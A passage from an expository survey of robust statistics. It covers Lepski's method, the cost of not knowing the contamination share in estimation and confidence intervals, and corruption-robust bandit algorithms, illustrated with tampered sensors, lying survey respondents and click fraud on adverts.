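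Papers that apply Lepski's method to other problems report the same weakness. *Adaptive Huber Regression* (2017) notes that the method's effectiveness depends on how sharp the constants in the theoretical bounds are. *Adversarially Robust Topological Inference* (2022), which recovers the shape of a cloud of points from contaminated data, describes calibrating the method as more of an art. It also warns that, in its setting, a loose upper limit on the noise can determine the result, which then no longer adapts to the true noise level.

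Sometimes f depends on another unknown that can be roughly estimated from the data. Jain and colleagues give the example of a random network in which each pair of nodes is linked with the same probability p, and the adversary controls the links of some nodes. The guarantee for estimating p depends on p itself. They first run the method with the largest tolerable budget to get a rough value of p, insert that value into f, and then apply the selection rule. Using the rough value adds negligible error except in extreme cases.

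The true share must also lie below the method's breakdown point. Above it, no run has a guarantee, but the rule still returns an answer because the largest β has nothing to be compared with and passes automatically. So the designer must still assume something about the budget, though much less than a tight bound.

### Why the data don't reveal the share

It might seem simpler to estimate ε first and enter it. The obstacle is that the same data can fit several shares. Let f now stand for the distribution of honest readings and g for that of false ones. For any smaller share ε′, *Density Estimation with Contaminated Data* defines a new honest distribution

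$$f'=\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon'}\,f+\frac{\varepsilon-\varepsilon'}{1-\varepsilon'}\,g$$

and the two mixtures are then identical:

$$(1-\varepsilon)f+\varepsilon g=(1-\varepsilon')f'+\varepsilon' g$$

In the earlier example, 9,500 readings are near 20 degrees and 500 are near 25. With ε = 5%, all 500 are false. With ε′ = 2%, 200 are false and the other 300 are honest readings from a warm corner, which are about 3.1% of the 9,800 honest readings.

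If the team knows that honest readings are Gaussian, it can rule out the warm corner. It still can't tell what share of the sensors the adversary controls, because an adversary who controls 10% of them can let half of those report honest-looking values. At best, the team can learn the smallest share that could explain the data.

This ambiguity adds little error to an average, but some estimates depend directly on ε, the share of false readings. Suppose the team wants to know what fraction of honest sensors' readings are near 20 degrees, and no false readings fall there. The observed fraction is then 1−ε times the honest one. If ε is 5%, the observed fraction is 5% too low, and the team can correct it by dividing by 0.95 only if it knows ε. The paper proves that a team that doesn't know ε can't avoid an error of order ε, even when the false readings are smoothly distributed and rare at the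 point of interest.

### Two unknowns

If the team assumes only that honest readings have a finite variance σ², it needs a tight bound on just one of σ and ε to reach the best achievable error, which is of order σ√ε. If the bound is on ε, the team can trim that share of readings from both ends. If it is on σ, the team can repeatedly remove the reading farthest from the mean until the remaining spread is of order σ.

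When both are unknown, Jain and colleagues show that no method can guarantee an error of at most Cσ√ε plus a fixed tolerance, whatever the constant C. Take a tolerance of one degree and data in which 90% of the readings are 20 degrees and 10% are 41. Two buildings could have produced them:

- In one, every honest sensor reads exactly 20, so σ is zero. An adversary with a budget just over 10% has made a tenth of all sensors read 41. The target error is C·0·√ε + 1, so the answer must lie between 19 and 21.
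- In the other, nobody has tampered with anything, and a tenth of the sensors sit beside a boiler. The true average is 22.1. The target error is Cσ·0 + 1, so the answer must lie between 21.1 and 23.1.

No number satisfies both conditions. For a larger tolerance, one moves the boiler readings further away.

The selection rule fails here because it needs candidates that can be ordered from cautious to bold. With one parameter, a larger β is always more cautious, so each candidate can be checked against the more cautious ones. With two parameters, a large share with a small spread is neither more nor less cautious than a small share with a large spread, and both settings can look valid while giving different answers.

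*Density Estimation with Contaminated Data* proves a similar result for the frequency of readings near a point. If the false readings can have any distribution, not knowing the contamination share increases the error by only a logarithmic factor when the smoothness of the honest curve is known. The same holds when the share is known and the smoothness is not. If both are unknown, no method can achieve an error rate that depends only on their true values. Given a lower limit on the smoothness, the error can still go to zero as the sample grows, provided the contamination share also shrinks to zero.

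An unknown spread is less harmful when the shape of the honest distribution is fixed. For Gaussian readings, doubling σ doubles the median's error, and the team can compute the median without knowing σ or ε. The counterexample works because it leaves the shape unrestricted, so the honest distribution can include a boiler.

### False readings with honest noise

Restricting the false readings can help even more. In *mean-shift contamination*, a false sensor's readings have the same random noise as an honest sensor's but are centred on a wrong temperature that the adversary chooses. A sensor moved next to a heater would behave like this.

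Huber's adversary keeps the error above a floor by filling in the exact difference between two normal curves. That difference has a sharp corner at the midpoint, which noisy sensors cannot produce. Noise blurs the distribution of the sensors' centres, but the team knows the shape of the blur and can undo it with enough readings. The true temperature is then the one value where more than half of the sensors are centred.

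*Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* establishes the minimax rates in one dimension. If k of n sensors are false, with k between √n and n/4, the error is of order

$$\sigma\,\frac{k}{n}\Big/\sqrt{\log(ek^2/n)}$$

Ignoring constants and taking σ = 1, 5% contamination gives an error of 0.024 degrees with 10,000 sensors and 0.017 with a million, compared with 0.05 under Huber's model either way. The error goes to zero as the number of sensors grows, but very slowly. The team doesn't need to know k, because a version based on Lepski's method achieves the same rates without it. Not knowing σ doesn't worsen the rates either. At k = n/2 the problem becomes unsolvable, because as many sensors can then be measuring a wrong temperature as the true one.

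*Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2025) gives the first fast algorithm for many dimensions. It works for any contaminated share ε up to 49%, even when ε is unknown. For shares closer to one half, the paper uses Lepski's method over values of 1/(1−2ε), which grows as ε approaches one half.

These results depend on knowing the exact shape of the noise, and the amount of data needed varies greatly with that shape. Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026) found in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination* that the number of readings needed for an error of t grows exponentially in (ε/t)² for Gaussian noise, but only about as fast as 1/t for noise spread evenly over an interval. The sharp edges of the even distribution remain after the mixing and make the centre easier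 to locate. Some very smooth noise distributions erase fine detail completely, so no amount of data brings the error to zero.

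## Proofs for an unknown budget: confidence intervals become much wider

For 10,000 Gaussian readings, the 95% error bound for the median is 0.16 degrees if 5% of the sensors are false and 0.035 degrees if none are. A team that wants to report a margin of error for its median therefore needs to know ε, the fraction of false sensors, which it can't learn from the data.

If the team is sure that at most 5% of the sensors are false, it can assume the worst and report plus or minus 0.16 degrees, an interval 0.33 degrees long. This is safe, but even with unlimited data and no false sensors, the same formula still gives a length of 0.26 degrees (0.13 with the exact worst-case bias of 0.066). An *adaptive confidence interval* would be shorter when fewer sensors are false. It must contain the true temperature with probability at least 95% for every ε from 0 to 5% and every distribution of false readings,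 but its length may depend on the true ε.

Luo and Gao found how short such an interval can be under Huber's model. With ε known, the best length is of order 1/√n + ε. With ε unknown, it is of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\log n}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}$$

The left-hand term remains when ε is zero, so even a team with clean data gets a wider interval if it can't rule out contamination. Ignoring constants, halving 1/√log n means quadrupling log n, which takes n⁴ readings instead of n. A team with 100 readings would need 100 million, whereas 400 would be enough if it knew its data were clean. The other term also shrinks slowly, by a factor of only 1.4 when ε falls from 1% to 0.01%.

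### How clean data can hide a shift

The lower bound rests on a disguise similar to the earlier one with two temperatures, except that one of the two buildings now has no false sensors at all. In the first building every sensor is honest and the temperature is 20 degrees. In the second it is 20 + r, and 5% of the sensors are false. The adversary wants the second building's readings to look like the first's. If x is the distance from 20 degrees and φ is the standard normal density, the false readings need the density

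$$q(x)=\frac{\varphi(x)-0.95\,\varphi(x-r)}{0.05}=20\,\varphi(x)-19\,\varphi(x-r)$$

This density is negative far to the right, which no real density can be. The ratio φ(x−r)/φ(x) grows without limit with x, so far enough out the honest readings alone are too common for the disguise to work. For small r this starts at about x = 0.05/r. If r is 0.01, the disguise fails only beyond 25.1 degrees, where fewer than one honest reading in six million falls. A team with a million readings will probably see none there, so it can't tell the buildings apart, and an interval that is valid in both must contain 20.00 and 20.01.

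In general, the most extreme of n Gaussian readings lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations from the centre, so the adversary can hide a shift of order 1/√log n. If a share ε of the first building's readings is also false, the adversary can tamper with the tail of those readings. The team can then trust the tail only up to the point beyond which about a share ε of honest readings lie, which produces the term with log(1/ε).

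### Building an interval from the tails

The median uses the middle of the data, where a small shift is easy to hide. Luo and Gao build their interval from the tails instead:

1. Choose a distance t, for example two standard deviations. An honest reading falls more than t below the truth with probability 1−Φ(t), here 2.3%.
2. Find the reading that has twice that share of the data, 4.6%, below it, and add t. On clean data around 20 degrees, this reading is 18.31 and the result is 20.31.
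3. Subtract 2/t, here one degree, to get a lower limit of 19.31 for the true temperature.
4. Do the same from the top of the data to get an upper limit, here 20.69.
5. Repeat this for every t from 1.6 up to a maximum that grows with n. Keep the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit.

The lower limit in step 3 is safe because Huber's adversary can add readings but can't remove honest ones. About 15.9% of honest readings lie below 19 degrees, so they make up at least 15.1% of all readings even if 5% of the sensors are false. Apart from sampling error, the reading found in step 2 therefore can't be above 19, and the result of step 2 can't be above 21, which is the truth plus 2/t. If the adversary adds very low readings, the lower limit moves down and becomes less informative, but it is still valid. All the limits hold simultaneously with probability 95%, so their intersection also has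 95% coverage.

A larger t gives a smaller margin, 2/t, but only while the tail beyond t holds more honest readings than false ones. With ample data, t can be as large as about 2.3 if ε is 1%, and about 3.7 if ε is 0.01%. The team doesn't have to find the best t, because the intersection in step 5 is never longer than the interval at that t. The intersection is therefore guaranteed to be at most 4/t long, which is 1.7 degrees in the first case and 1.1 degrees in the second.

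Those are long intervals for readings with a standard deviation of one degree. The following lengths, in degrees, come from the formulas above for clean data and 95% coverage:

| Readings | Ordinary interval, data known to be clean | Shift that 5% false sensors can hide | Adaptive interval | Median interval for a 5% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.039 | 0.012 | 1.24 | 0.33 |
| 1 million | 0.0039 | 0.010 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
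| 100 million | 0.0004 | 0.008 | 0.73 | 0.26 |

With 100 million readings, not knowing the budget makes any valid interval at least twenty times as long as it would be with clean data. The adaptive interval is optimal only up to a constant factor, and that factor makes it longer than the plain median interval in every row. It would need more than 10⁴⁰ readings to become shorter. For a team with a credible limit of 5%, the median interval is the better choice. For a limit of 49%, Luo and Gao intersect a more cautious version of their interval with a wide one around the median, but the cautious version has no effect below about two billion readings.

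Lowering the limit itself, meaning the largest share of false sensors the team has to allow for, is more useful. Luo and Gao show that the extra width from not knowing the true share shrinks roughly in proportion to this limit, and disappears if the limit is 1/√n, or 100 false sensors in 10,000. Inspecting the sensors to establish such a limit can therefore narrow the interval more than collecting more readings.

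### When the tails don't help

Everything so far depends on the Gaussian's very thin tails. Suppose the honest readings instead follow a Laplace distribution, whose density falls off as e^(−|x|). Shifting it by r raises the density by at most a factor of e^r, even far out in the tails. If e^r is at most 20/19, an adversary who controls 5% of the sensors can hide the shift completely, so even a team with unlimited data could not detect a shift of 0.051. Luo and Gao prove that no adaptive interval shrinks for Laplace data, or for Student's t distributions, which have even heavier tails.

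Thinner tails make the problem easier. If each honest error is the average of three independent errors spread evenly over an interval, the best adaptive confidence interval has length of order (1/n + ε)^(1/3). For a million clean readings that is about 0.01, compared with 0.001 when ε is known. When the budget is known, the Gaussian, Laplace and averaged-uniform cases all have the same rate, 1/√n + ε, so the shape of the tail matters only when the budget is unknown.

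The team also needs to know the exact spread of the honest readings. Suppose it knows σ only to within 1%. A Gaussian with standard deviation 0.99σ has thinner tails than one with standard deviation σ, so if the honest readings follow the narrower one, the adversary can choose corrupted readings that make the whole sample look like the wider one with its mean shifted by about 0.04σ. The team can't detect this shift however many readings it collects. But knowing ε to within a factor of two restores the rate σ(1/√n + ε) even if σ is unknown, because the median interval then needs only a rough estimate of σ.

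An adversary who can delete honest readings as well as add false ones can remove the part of the tail that would reveal the attack. With a budget of 5%, it can turn Gaussian readings centered at 20.125 degrees into Gaussian readings centered at 20, so no adaptive interval can be reliably shorter than 0.125 degrees. Real sensors are rarely exactly Gaussian with a precisely known spread, and real adversaries may well delete data, so in most applications the interval for the largest plausible budget is probably the best available.

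### Many measurements at once

When each weather station reports d measurements, the interval becomes a region in d dimensions, and its diameter takes the place of length. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, proved that for Gaussian data with known covariance the best diameter is of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\log(n/d)}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}$$

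The dimension has little effect on the left-hand term. With a million stations, going from one measurement per station to 100 raises that term by 22%, while the ordinary sampling error √(d/n) rises tenfold.

The construction projects the data onto each direction and computes a lower limit from the tail, as in one dimension. Each limit excludes part of the space, and the region is what remains. Computing the region takes time exponential in d.

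Diakonikolas and colleagues also give evidence that no fast method can match it. They work in the *statistical-query model*, in which an algorithm chooses functions with values between −1 and 1 and receives each function's average over the data distribution, correct to within a tolerance τ, instead of seeing individual data points. Estimating an average this accurately takes about 1/τ² data points. Many common procedures fit this model, including many gradient-based optimisation methods. To reach a diameter of order 1/√m, an algorithm in this model needs either a number of queries exponential in a power of d, or a tolerance so small that the number of data points required grows like d raised to a multiple of m.

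The hard case is a shift along one secret direction. In every direction perpendicular to it, the data are exactly Gaussian. Along the secret direction, the adversary chooses the false readings so that the averages of x, x² and so on up to x^m match those of an unshifted Gaussian, even though the shift can be of order 1/√m. To detect the shift, a query must either nearly align with the secret direction or pick up a very faint signal from higher powers of x. The theorem doesn't cover algorithms that use individual data points in some other way, so it is strong evidence of a barrier but not a proof for all algorithms.

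Their algorithm comes close to this barrier. It starts from an ordinary robust estimate of the centre and tries a list of contamination shares δ. For each δ, it solves a linear program to check whether weights of at most 1/((1−δ)n) on the data points can make the weighted averages of low powers match those of a Gaussian around that estimate. The smallest δ that passes sets the radius of a ball around the estimate. The algorithm needs d^O(m) data points and similar running time, and adds a term of order 1/√m to the best diameter.

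The constants currently rule out practical use. Matching just the first two powers requires m to be at least 8, so 100 measurements per station would require 100⁸ stations, and the radius would still be 7.8 standard deviations. By contrast, adaptive estimates of the centre can be computed in polynomial time and don't need a longer error bound.

### Other models, other costs

Luo and Gao prove a general link between confidence intervals and hypothesis tests. Up to constants, the best adaptive interval is as long as the largest shift that an adversary can disguise as a different amount of contamination. The size of this shift depends on what the adversary is allowed to change. The table gives the order of the interval's length in each case, assuming σ = 1 and true probabilities well away from 0 and 1.

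| What the team wants to know | ε known | ε unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mean, arbitrary false readings | 1/√n + ε | 1/√log n + 1/√log(1/ε) |
| Gaussian mean, false readings with honest noise | 1/√n + ε/√log(enε²) | n^(−1/4) + √ε/√log(enε²) |
| Slope of a line, only the noise corrupted | 1/((1−ε)√n) | 1/((1−ε)√n) |
| Probability of a yes, one answer per person | 1/√n + ε | constant |
| Link probability in a network of n nodes | 1/n + ε/√n | does not shrink as ε falls |

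In the second row, the logarithm counts as 1 whenever it is smaller than 1.

Suppose the team wants to estimate the slope β that relates temperature to altitude. Station i has altitude xᵢ, measured in standard units, and reports yᵢ = βxᵢ + zᵢ. A share ε of the errors zᵢ can take any value, but the errors don't depend on the altitudes. To test a candidate slope b, the team computes the residuals yᵢ − bxᵢ, multiplies the sign of each by xᵢ and averages the products. If b is correct, the residuals are just the errors zᵢ, so the average differs from zero only by a random error of about 1/√n, however large the arbitrary errors are. The team keeps every b whose average lies within 1.96/√n of zero.

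This interval is valid for any ε, even if all the errors are false. More contamination only makes it longer, because fewer honest stations are left to reveal a wrong slope. With 10,000 stations, the length is at most about 0.05 if 5% of the errors are false and about 0.10 if half are. *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* extends the idea to p explanatory variables. The method first removes the part of x and y that the other variables explain, then replaces the sign with a smooth function. If n is large compared with p², the interval is as short, up to a constant factor, as the best interval for known ε.

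The slope's confidence interval avoids this widening because the altitudes are clean and independent of the errors. If the adversary can also falsify altitudes, the best possible error again includes a term of order ε, and the residuals at the true slope no longer average out. The intercept's confidence interval does widen, because estimating the intercept alone is the same problem as estimating a mean.

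**Mean-shift contamination.** In this model, false readings have shifted means but the same noise as the others. Statisticians also call it Efron's two-groups model and use it for large batches of experiments, such as tests of thousands of genes, where most show no effect and an unknown share do. *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model* (Wang, Chai and Gao, 2026) found that the widening of confidence intervals from not knowing this share is polynomial in n, much milder than under Huber's model.

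A small calculation shows where n^(−1/4) comes from. In one building, all sensors are centred on 20 degrees. In another, 95% are centred on 20 + Δ and 5% on 20 − 19Δ. The average reading is 20 in both, and the variance is only 19Δ² larger in the second. Since n readings estimate a variance of one to within about 1.4/√n, a shift of 0.027 degrees changes the variance by only about as much as sampling error does with 10,000 readings. Because the change in variance depends on the square of the shift, halving the shift that can go undetected takes 16 times as much data, whereas halving the width of an ordinary interval takes four times as much.

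If the team doesn't know σ, it can't use a change in variance to detect the adversary, who can also match the third moments. The first detectable difference is then of order Δ⁴. Wang and colleagues prove that no adaptive interval can be shorter than order n^(−1/8), so halving the length takes 256 times as much data. If the team must allow for more than a third of the sensors being false, the bound worsens to n^(−1/16).

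Their method scans candidate temperatures. For each one, it subtracts the honest sensors' contribution from the data and checks whether the remainder could be a genuine mixture of wrongly centred sensors. However, the team has to choose this model in advance. Wang and colleagues show that an interval valid against every Huber adversary can't also attain the shorter length when the contamination is of the milder kind. They justify the milder model by arguing that many laboratories control the measurement well but not the samples, as when a few cells of the wrong type get into a sequencing run. An analyst who receives only the final data file has less reason to assume the milder model.

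**Yes-or-no data.** Suppose 10% of the answers in a survey are yes. The true probability of a yes may be 10%, with everyone answering honestly, or zero, with a tenth of the respondents lying. The lies can't be spotted as outliers, because each answer takes only two values. Cho, Luo and Gao (2025), in *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion*, use this example to show that an interval valid in both cases must be at least 0.1 long, whatever the sample size.

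The cost is smaller near the ends of the scale. If at most 10% of the answers are false, the honest yeses make up at least 0.9p of all answers, where p is the true probability, so p is at most the observed share divided by 0.9. The same reasoning applies to the noes. Leaving sampling error aside, this gives:

- from 0.444 to 0.556 if half of the answers are yes;
- from 0 to 0.111 if 10% are yes;
- from 0 to 0.011 if 1% are yes.

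If a survey has almost no yeses, liars can't have distorted the result much. They would have had to say yes to hide a low probability p of a yes, or outnumber the honest yeses to hide a high one. Cho and colleagues therefore work out the best confidence interval length, up to a constant factor, for each p and not just the worst one.

They do the same when each unit reports the number of successes in m trials, for example a machine that runs m tests. For p well inside the range, the best adaptive length is of order

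$$\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\log n}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}\right)+\frac1m$$

With m = 1, the final term dominates and the interval doesn't shrink. As m grows, the counts become closer to Gaussian and develop tails, and the widening seen in the Gaussian case dominates instead. For every m, a point estimate of p can achieve the same rate without knowing ε as it could with ε known.

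**Networks with corrupted nodes.** In the random network described earlier, the adversary controls the links of a share ε of the nodes. The best error for estimating the link probability p is of the same order as in the binomial problem with m = n, and an adaptive estimate can nearly reach it. However, Cho and colleagues show that the best length of a confidence interval for p can't decrease as ε goes to zero.

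The difference arises because corruption spreads further in a network. In the binomial problem, a corrupted unit affects only its own count, but a corrupted node also affects entries in the records of honest nodes, since every link belongs to two nodes. The adversary can use this to make a network with two communities, whose members link at different rates, look like a uniform one. An adaptive interval that shrank with ε would tell the two networks apart, and so would detect communities in cases where earlier work on community detection proved that no test can.

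## Proofs for learning by trial: rewards corrupted by an unknown total

In the problems so far, the team had all its data before it computed anything. The advert website described earlier gets its data one visitor at a time, and its choices determine what data it gets. Suppose visitors click on advert A 30% of the time and on advert B 20% of the time, but the website doesn't know these rates. It shows each visitor one advert, records a score of 1 for a click or 0 for no click, and never finds out what that visitor would have done with the other advert. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits.

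The usual measure of success is regret, the total reward that the learner (here the website's software) gives up, on average, by not choosing the best option every time. Showing B instead of A loses 0.1 clicks per visitor, a difference called the gap, Δ. If the number of visitors, T, is one million, showing B to everyone gives a regret of 100,000 clicks.

A standard algorithm, active arm elimination, alternates between the adverts and puts a confidence interval around each click rate, with a half-width of about √(log T/n) after n showings. Once the intervals no longer overlap, it permanently drops the worse advert. This takes on the order of log T/Δ² showings of B, so the regret is of order log T/Δ. Ignoring constants, B is shown about 1,400 times, at a loss of about 138 clicks.

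Dropping an advert for good is dangerous if someone tampers with the scores. A rival who hides every click on A and fakes a click at every showing of B can separate the intervals after about 56 showings of each. The website then drops A and shows B to nearly all of its million visitors, although the total corruption, C, is only about 62.

If the website knows C, it can add C/n to the half-width of each interval, because a total corruption of C shifts an average of n scores by at most C/n. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, proved that the regret is then of order (log T + C)/Δ. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, improved this to log T/Δ + KC, where K is the number of options. With more than two options, the first term becomes a sum over all the inferior ones. But widening the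 intervals for an assumed budget β delays the decision, and so adds regret, even if nobody tampers. If the true total exceeds β, the rival may again get A dropped permanently.

### What the adversary sees

When C is unknown, the results depend on when the adversary acts. In the model of Lykouris and colleagues, the adversary knows the probability with which the learner will choose each option, but must change the scores before the learner draws an option at random. C is the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change to any option's score in that round. In the model of Wang and colleagues, the adversary sees which option the learner chose and then changes its score, so C includes only the changes to the scores of chosen options.

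Lykouris and colleagues motivate their model with click fraud, such as bots that search to trigger a competitor's advert and then don't click on it. But such a bot can see the advert before deciding whether to click, so the model in which the adversary sees the learner's choice may describe click fraud better.

### Learners at several speeds

If the choice is hidden, the learner can protect itself by randomising. The algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues runs about log₂ T copies of the elimination algorithm, 20 in the example, and assigns each visitor to one of them at random. Copy 1 gets about half of the visitors, copy 2 a quarter, and copy ℓ a share of 2^(−ℓ). The rival can't tell which copy will serve a visitor, so copy ℓ also receives, on average, only 2^(−ℓ) of the corruption. If C is 1,000, copy 10 receives about one unit and behaves almost as if its data were clean. As in Lepski's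 method, a short list of settings covers every possible budget, so the algorithm doesn't need to be given C.

The slow copies are reliable but serve few visitors, while the rival may have corrupted the data of the fast copies, which serve most of them. The algorithm therefore makes all faster copies drop an advert when a slower copy drops it. If a fast copy has no adverts left, it shows one from the fastest copy that still has any.

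The regret depends on how long a correction takes. Copy 10 must show B on the order of log T/Δ² times before it can drop B. Since it serves only about one visitor in C, about C·log T/Δ² visitors pass before it does so. The website may lose Δ clicks on each, for a total of about C·log T/Δ. The full guarantee also depends on the number of options, K, and is of order (KC + log T)/Δ, ignoring logarithmic factors.

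### Adding the corruption instead of multiplying it

In this guarantee, each unit of corruption does more damage when the gap is small. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) removes that effect with an algorithm that never permanently drops an advert. The algorithm works in epochs, each about four times as long as the last, and estimates the gaps in each epoch from that epoch's scores alone. If an advert seems worse than the best one by g, the algorithm shows it at random times in the next epoch, with the number of showings proportional to 1/g².

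If the rival spends C within an epoch of N visitors, it shifts each average by at most about 2C/N, apart from random error. The next epoch has at most 4KN visitors, so the learner can lose on the order of KC clicks there, and the effect of the shift fades in later epochs. The corruption therefore adds a term of order KC to the regret instead of multiplying the regret on clean data.

For two adverts, a gap of 0.1, a million visitors and C = 1,000, the formulas give the following values, ignoring constants and extra logarithmic factors:

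| Setting | Form of the regret | Clicks lost |
|---|---|---|
| No corruption | log T/Δ | 138 |
| C known | log T/Δ + KC | 2,138 |
| C unknown, choice hidden, Lykouris and colleagues | (KC + log T)/Δ | 20,138 |
| C unknown, choice hidden, Gupta and colleagues | KC + log T/Δ | 2,138 |

So when the choice is hidden, not knowing C need not worsen the order of the regret, but the factors left out of the table are large. For the multi-speed algorithm, even one extra factor of log(KT) raises 20,138 to about 290,000, more than the website could lose by showing B to everyone. Copy 10 serves only about 980 of the million visitors, too few to tell the adverts apart. The algorithm of Gupta and colleagues multiplies the number of times it shows each advert by 1,024 times a logarithm. With a failure probability of 1%, it would show the two adverts about equally often across all one million visitors and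 lose about 50,000 clicks, even if nobody tampered. The formulas describe how regret grows with C and Δ, but the difference between them matters only in much longer runs.

### Losses that knowing C can't prevent

Suppose the rival hides a third of A's clicks, so that both adverts seem to have a click rate of 20%. This uses 0.1 units of the budget per visitor on average, so 1,000 units last for about 10,000 visitors. During that time the website can only guess which advert is better. It shows B to about half of these visitors and loses 500 clicks, or C/2, whether or not it knows C.

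An adversary that sees the learner's choice can do more damage with the same budget. Wang and colleagues consider K options, only one of which gives a reward, a small amount ρ. The adversary erases the reward whenever the learner tries that option, which its budget C allows C/ρ times, and uses none of its budget when the learner tries another. The learner may have to try half of the options C/ρ times each before it finds the right one. Each fruitless try adds ρ to the regret, for a total of order KC.

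### Imitating another clean world

Not knowing C substantially increases the learner's loss when the adversary sees the learner's choice before corrupting the feedback. Zuo (2023) proves this in *Corruption-Robust Lipschitz Contextual Search* for a seller who posts a price for each customer and receives only a signal of whether the customer buys. The products differ in their features, and products with similar features have similar values (the Lipschitz condition). The seller loses the difference if the price is below the value and the whole value if the price is above it. The adversary can flip the signal after seeing the price, and C is the number of flipped signals.

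Suppose a seller who doesn't know C has a regret of R(T) on clean data. The proof compares two worlds:

1. In the clean world, every product is worth 0.5. Each price above 0.5 loses a sale worth 0.5, so the seller posts at most 2R(T) such prices.
2. In the corrupted world, every product is worth 1. Whenever the seller asks for more than 0.5, the adversary reports a refusal.
3. The signals are the same in both worlds, so the seller posts the same prices. The adversary therefore needs at most 2R(T) flips.
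4. For nearly every customer in the corrupted world, the seller charges 0.5 or less for something worth 1.

The regret in the corrupted world grows linearly with T. With one feature and a million customers, the best clean-data regret is of order √T = 1,000, and the adversary needs about 2,000 flips, or 0.2% of the signals, to cause regret of about 499,000. The adversary needs fewer flips when the seller does better on clean data.

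A seller who knew C could work out how often to test for tampering. Zuo's algorithm narrows down a price range for each group of similar products and charges the lower end, but tests the upper end once every τ customers. If the range is right, a test usually loses a sale. If the range is too low, the customer buys, and the seller restarts the search. Over T customers, the seller loses on the order of T/τ from tests and Cτ from underpricing between them. A seller who knows that C is 2,000 can balance these losses by testing every 22 customers, with a regret of order √(TC), or about 45,000. A seller who wants to keep the clean-data regret near 1,000 can test only about once every 1,000 customers, and Cτ is then two million, more than all the products are worth. The seller could test every 22 customers without knowing C, but would then have a regret of about 45,000 even if no signals were corrupted.

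The argument relies on tests adding a lot of loss. Zuo also considers a doctor who learns only whether each dose was too high or too low, and whose loss is the distance from the best dose. With one feature, the regret is of order C·log T, even though C is unknown and the adversary sees the dose. Testing a dose just above the current estimate adds almost no loss, so the doctor can test often, and an adversary who wants to make a different dose look best has to falsify the results of all those tests.

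The imitation also works on the website, because testing an advert loses clicks. On clean data, elimination shows B about 1,400 times. Suppose B's true click rate is 40% and the rival hides half of its clicks. B's rate then appears to be 20%, so the website shows A to nearly everyone and loses almost 100,000 clicks. The rival has to hide only about 280 clicks if it sees which advert the website chooses. If the choice were hidden and random, the rival would have to falsify B's score for every visitor, a total change of about 200,000.

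Running the algorithm at several budgets and comparing the results, as one can with estimates, doesn't solve the problem, because a website that has stopped showing B collects no data that could reveal the fraud. Wang and colleagues start with a large assumed budget and halve it in each new phase, making each phase longer than the last. When the assumed budget falls below C, the website may drop A, but by then it has already dropped most adverts that are much worse. The regret is of order √(KT) + KC², apart from logarithmic factors. In the example, this is about 21,000 clicks for C = 100 but two million for C = 1,000, where the guarantee is no longer useful. Wang and colleagues prove that if a guarantee adds a power of C to √T, that power must be at least 2. A weaker guarantee for clean data could allow a smaller power.

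### Options described by features

A website with thousands of adverts can't test each one thoroughly. In a *linear bandit*, d numbers describe each option, and the average reward is a weighted sum of these numbers. The weights are unknown but the same for every option, so the learner can estimate the rewards of options it has never tried. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gave a guarantee for the case where the adversary sees the learner's choice and C is unknown. This guarantee also contains C², so it becomes useless once C reaches the order of √T, and the paper raised the question of whether any robust algorithm could avoid this.

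He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, largely settled the question. If C is known, their algorithm has regret of order d√T + dC, the best possible up to logarithmic factors. It estimates the weights by regression and gives less influence to observations of options it knows little about, because a false reward there would distort the estimate most. If C is unknown, the designer enters an assumed budget β. The regret is then of order d√T + dβ if C is at most β, and may be linear in T if C is larger. They also prove that any algorithm with regret R on uncorrupted data has regret linear in T for some C of order R/d.

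With d = 10 and a million rounds, an assumed budget of β = 1,000 guarantees a regret of at most about 20,000, ignoring constants. Raising β to 10,000 protects against ten times as much corruption but increases that bound to about 110,000, even on clean data.

Results from 2026 fit this pattern. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) extends the impossibility result to Gaussian noise and confirms that overestimating C is safe but can increase the regret. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) explains another advantage the adversary gains from seeing the learner's choice. Many algorithms divide each reward by the probability of the choice that produced it. If the learner picks an option 1% of the time, and the adversary corrupts rewards only in those rounds, each unit of corruption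 is multiplied by 100. The paper's algorithm still achieves a regret of order √(dT·log K) + dC, but it needs to know C.

When the adversary cannot see the learner's current choice, *Contexts can be Cheap* (2022) achieved regret of order d√T + d^(3/2)·C without knowing the total corruption C. This matches the order that earlier work had reached with C known. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) extends the result to visitors whose features depend on those of the previous visitor.

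In practice, adapting to an unknown C may worsen results more than these rates suggest. *Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (2026) tested an algorithm that isn't given C on a problem in which each choice also uses up limited resources. Over 80,000 rounds with a corruption budget of 4,000, the tampering worsened its result by 1.3 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for an unprotected policy. But the adaptive algorithm performed visibly worse on clean data, and the paper doesn't claim that it is better overall.

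### When corruption grows with the number of rounds

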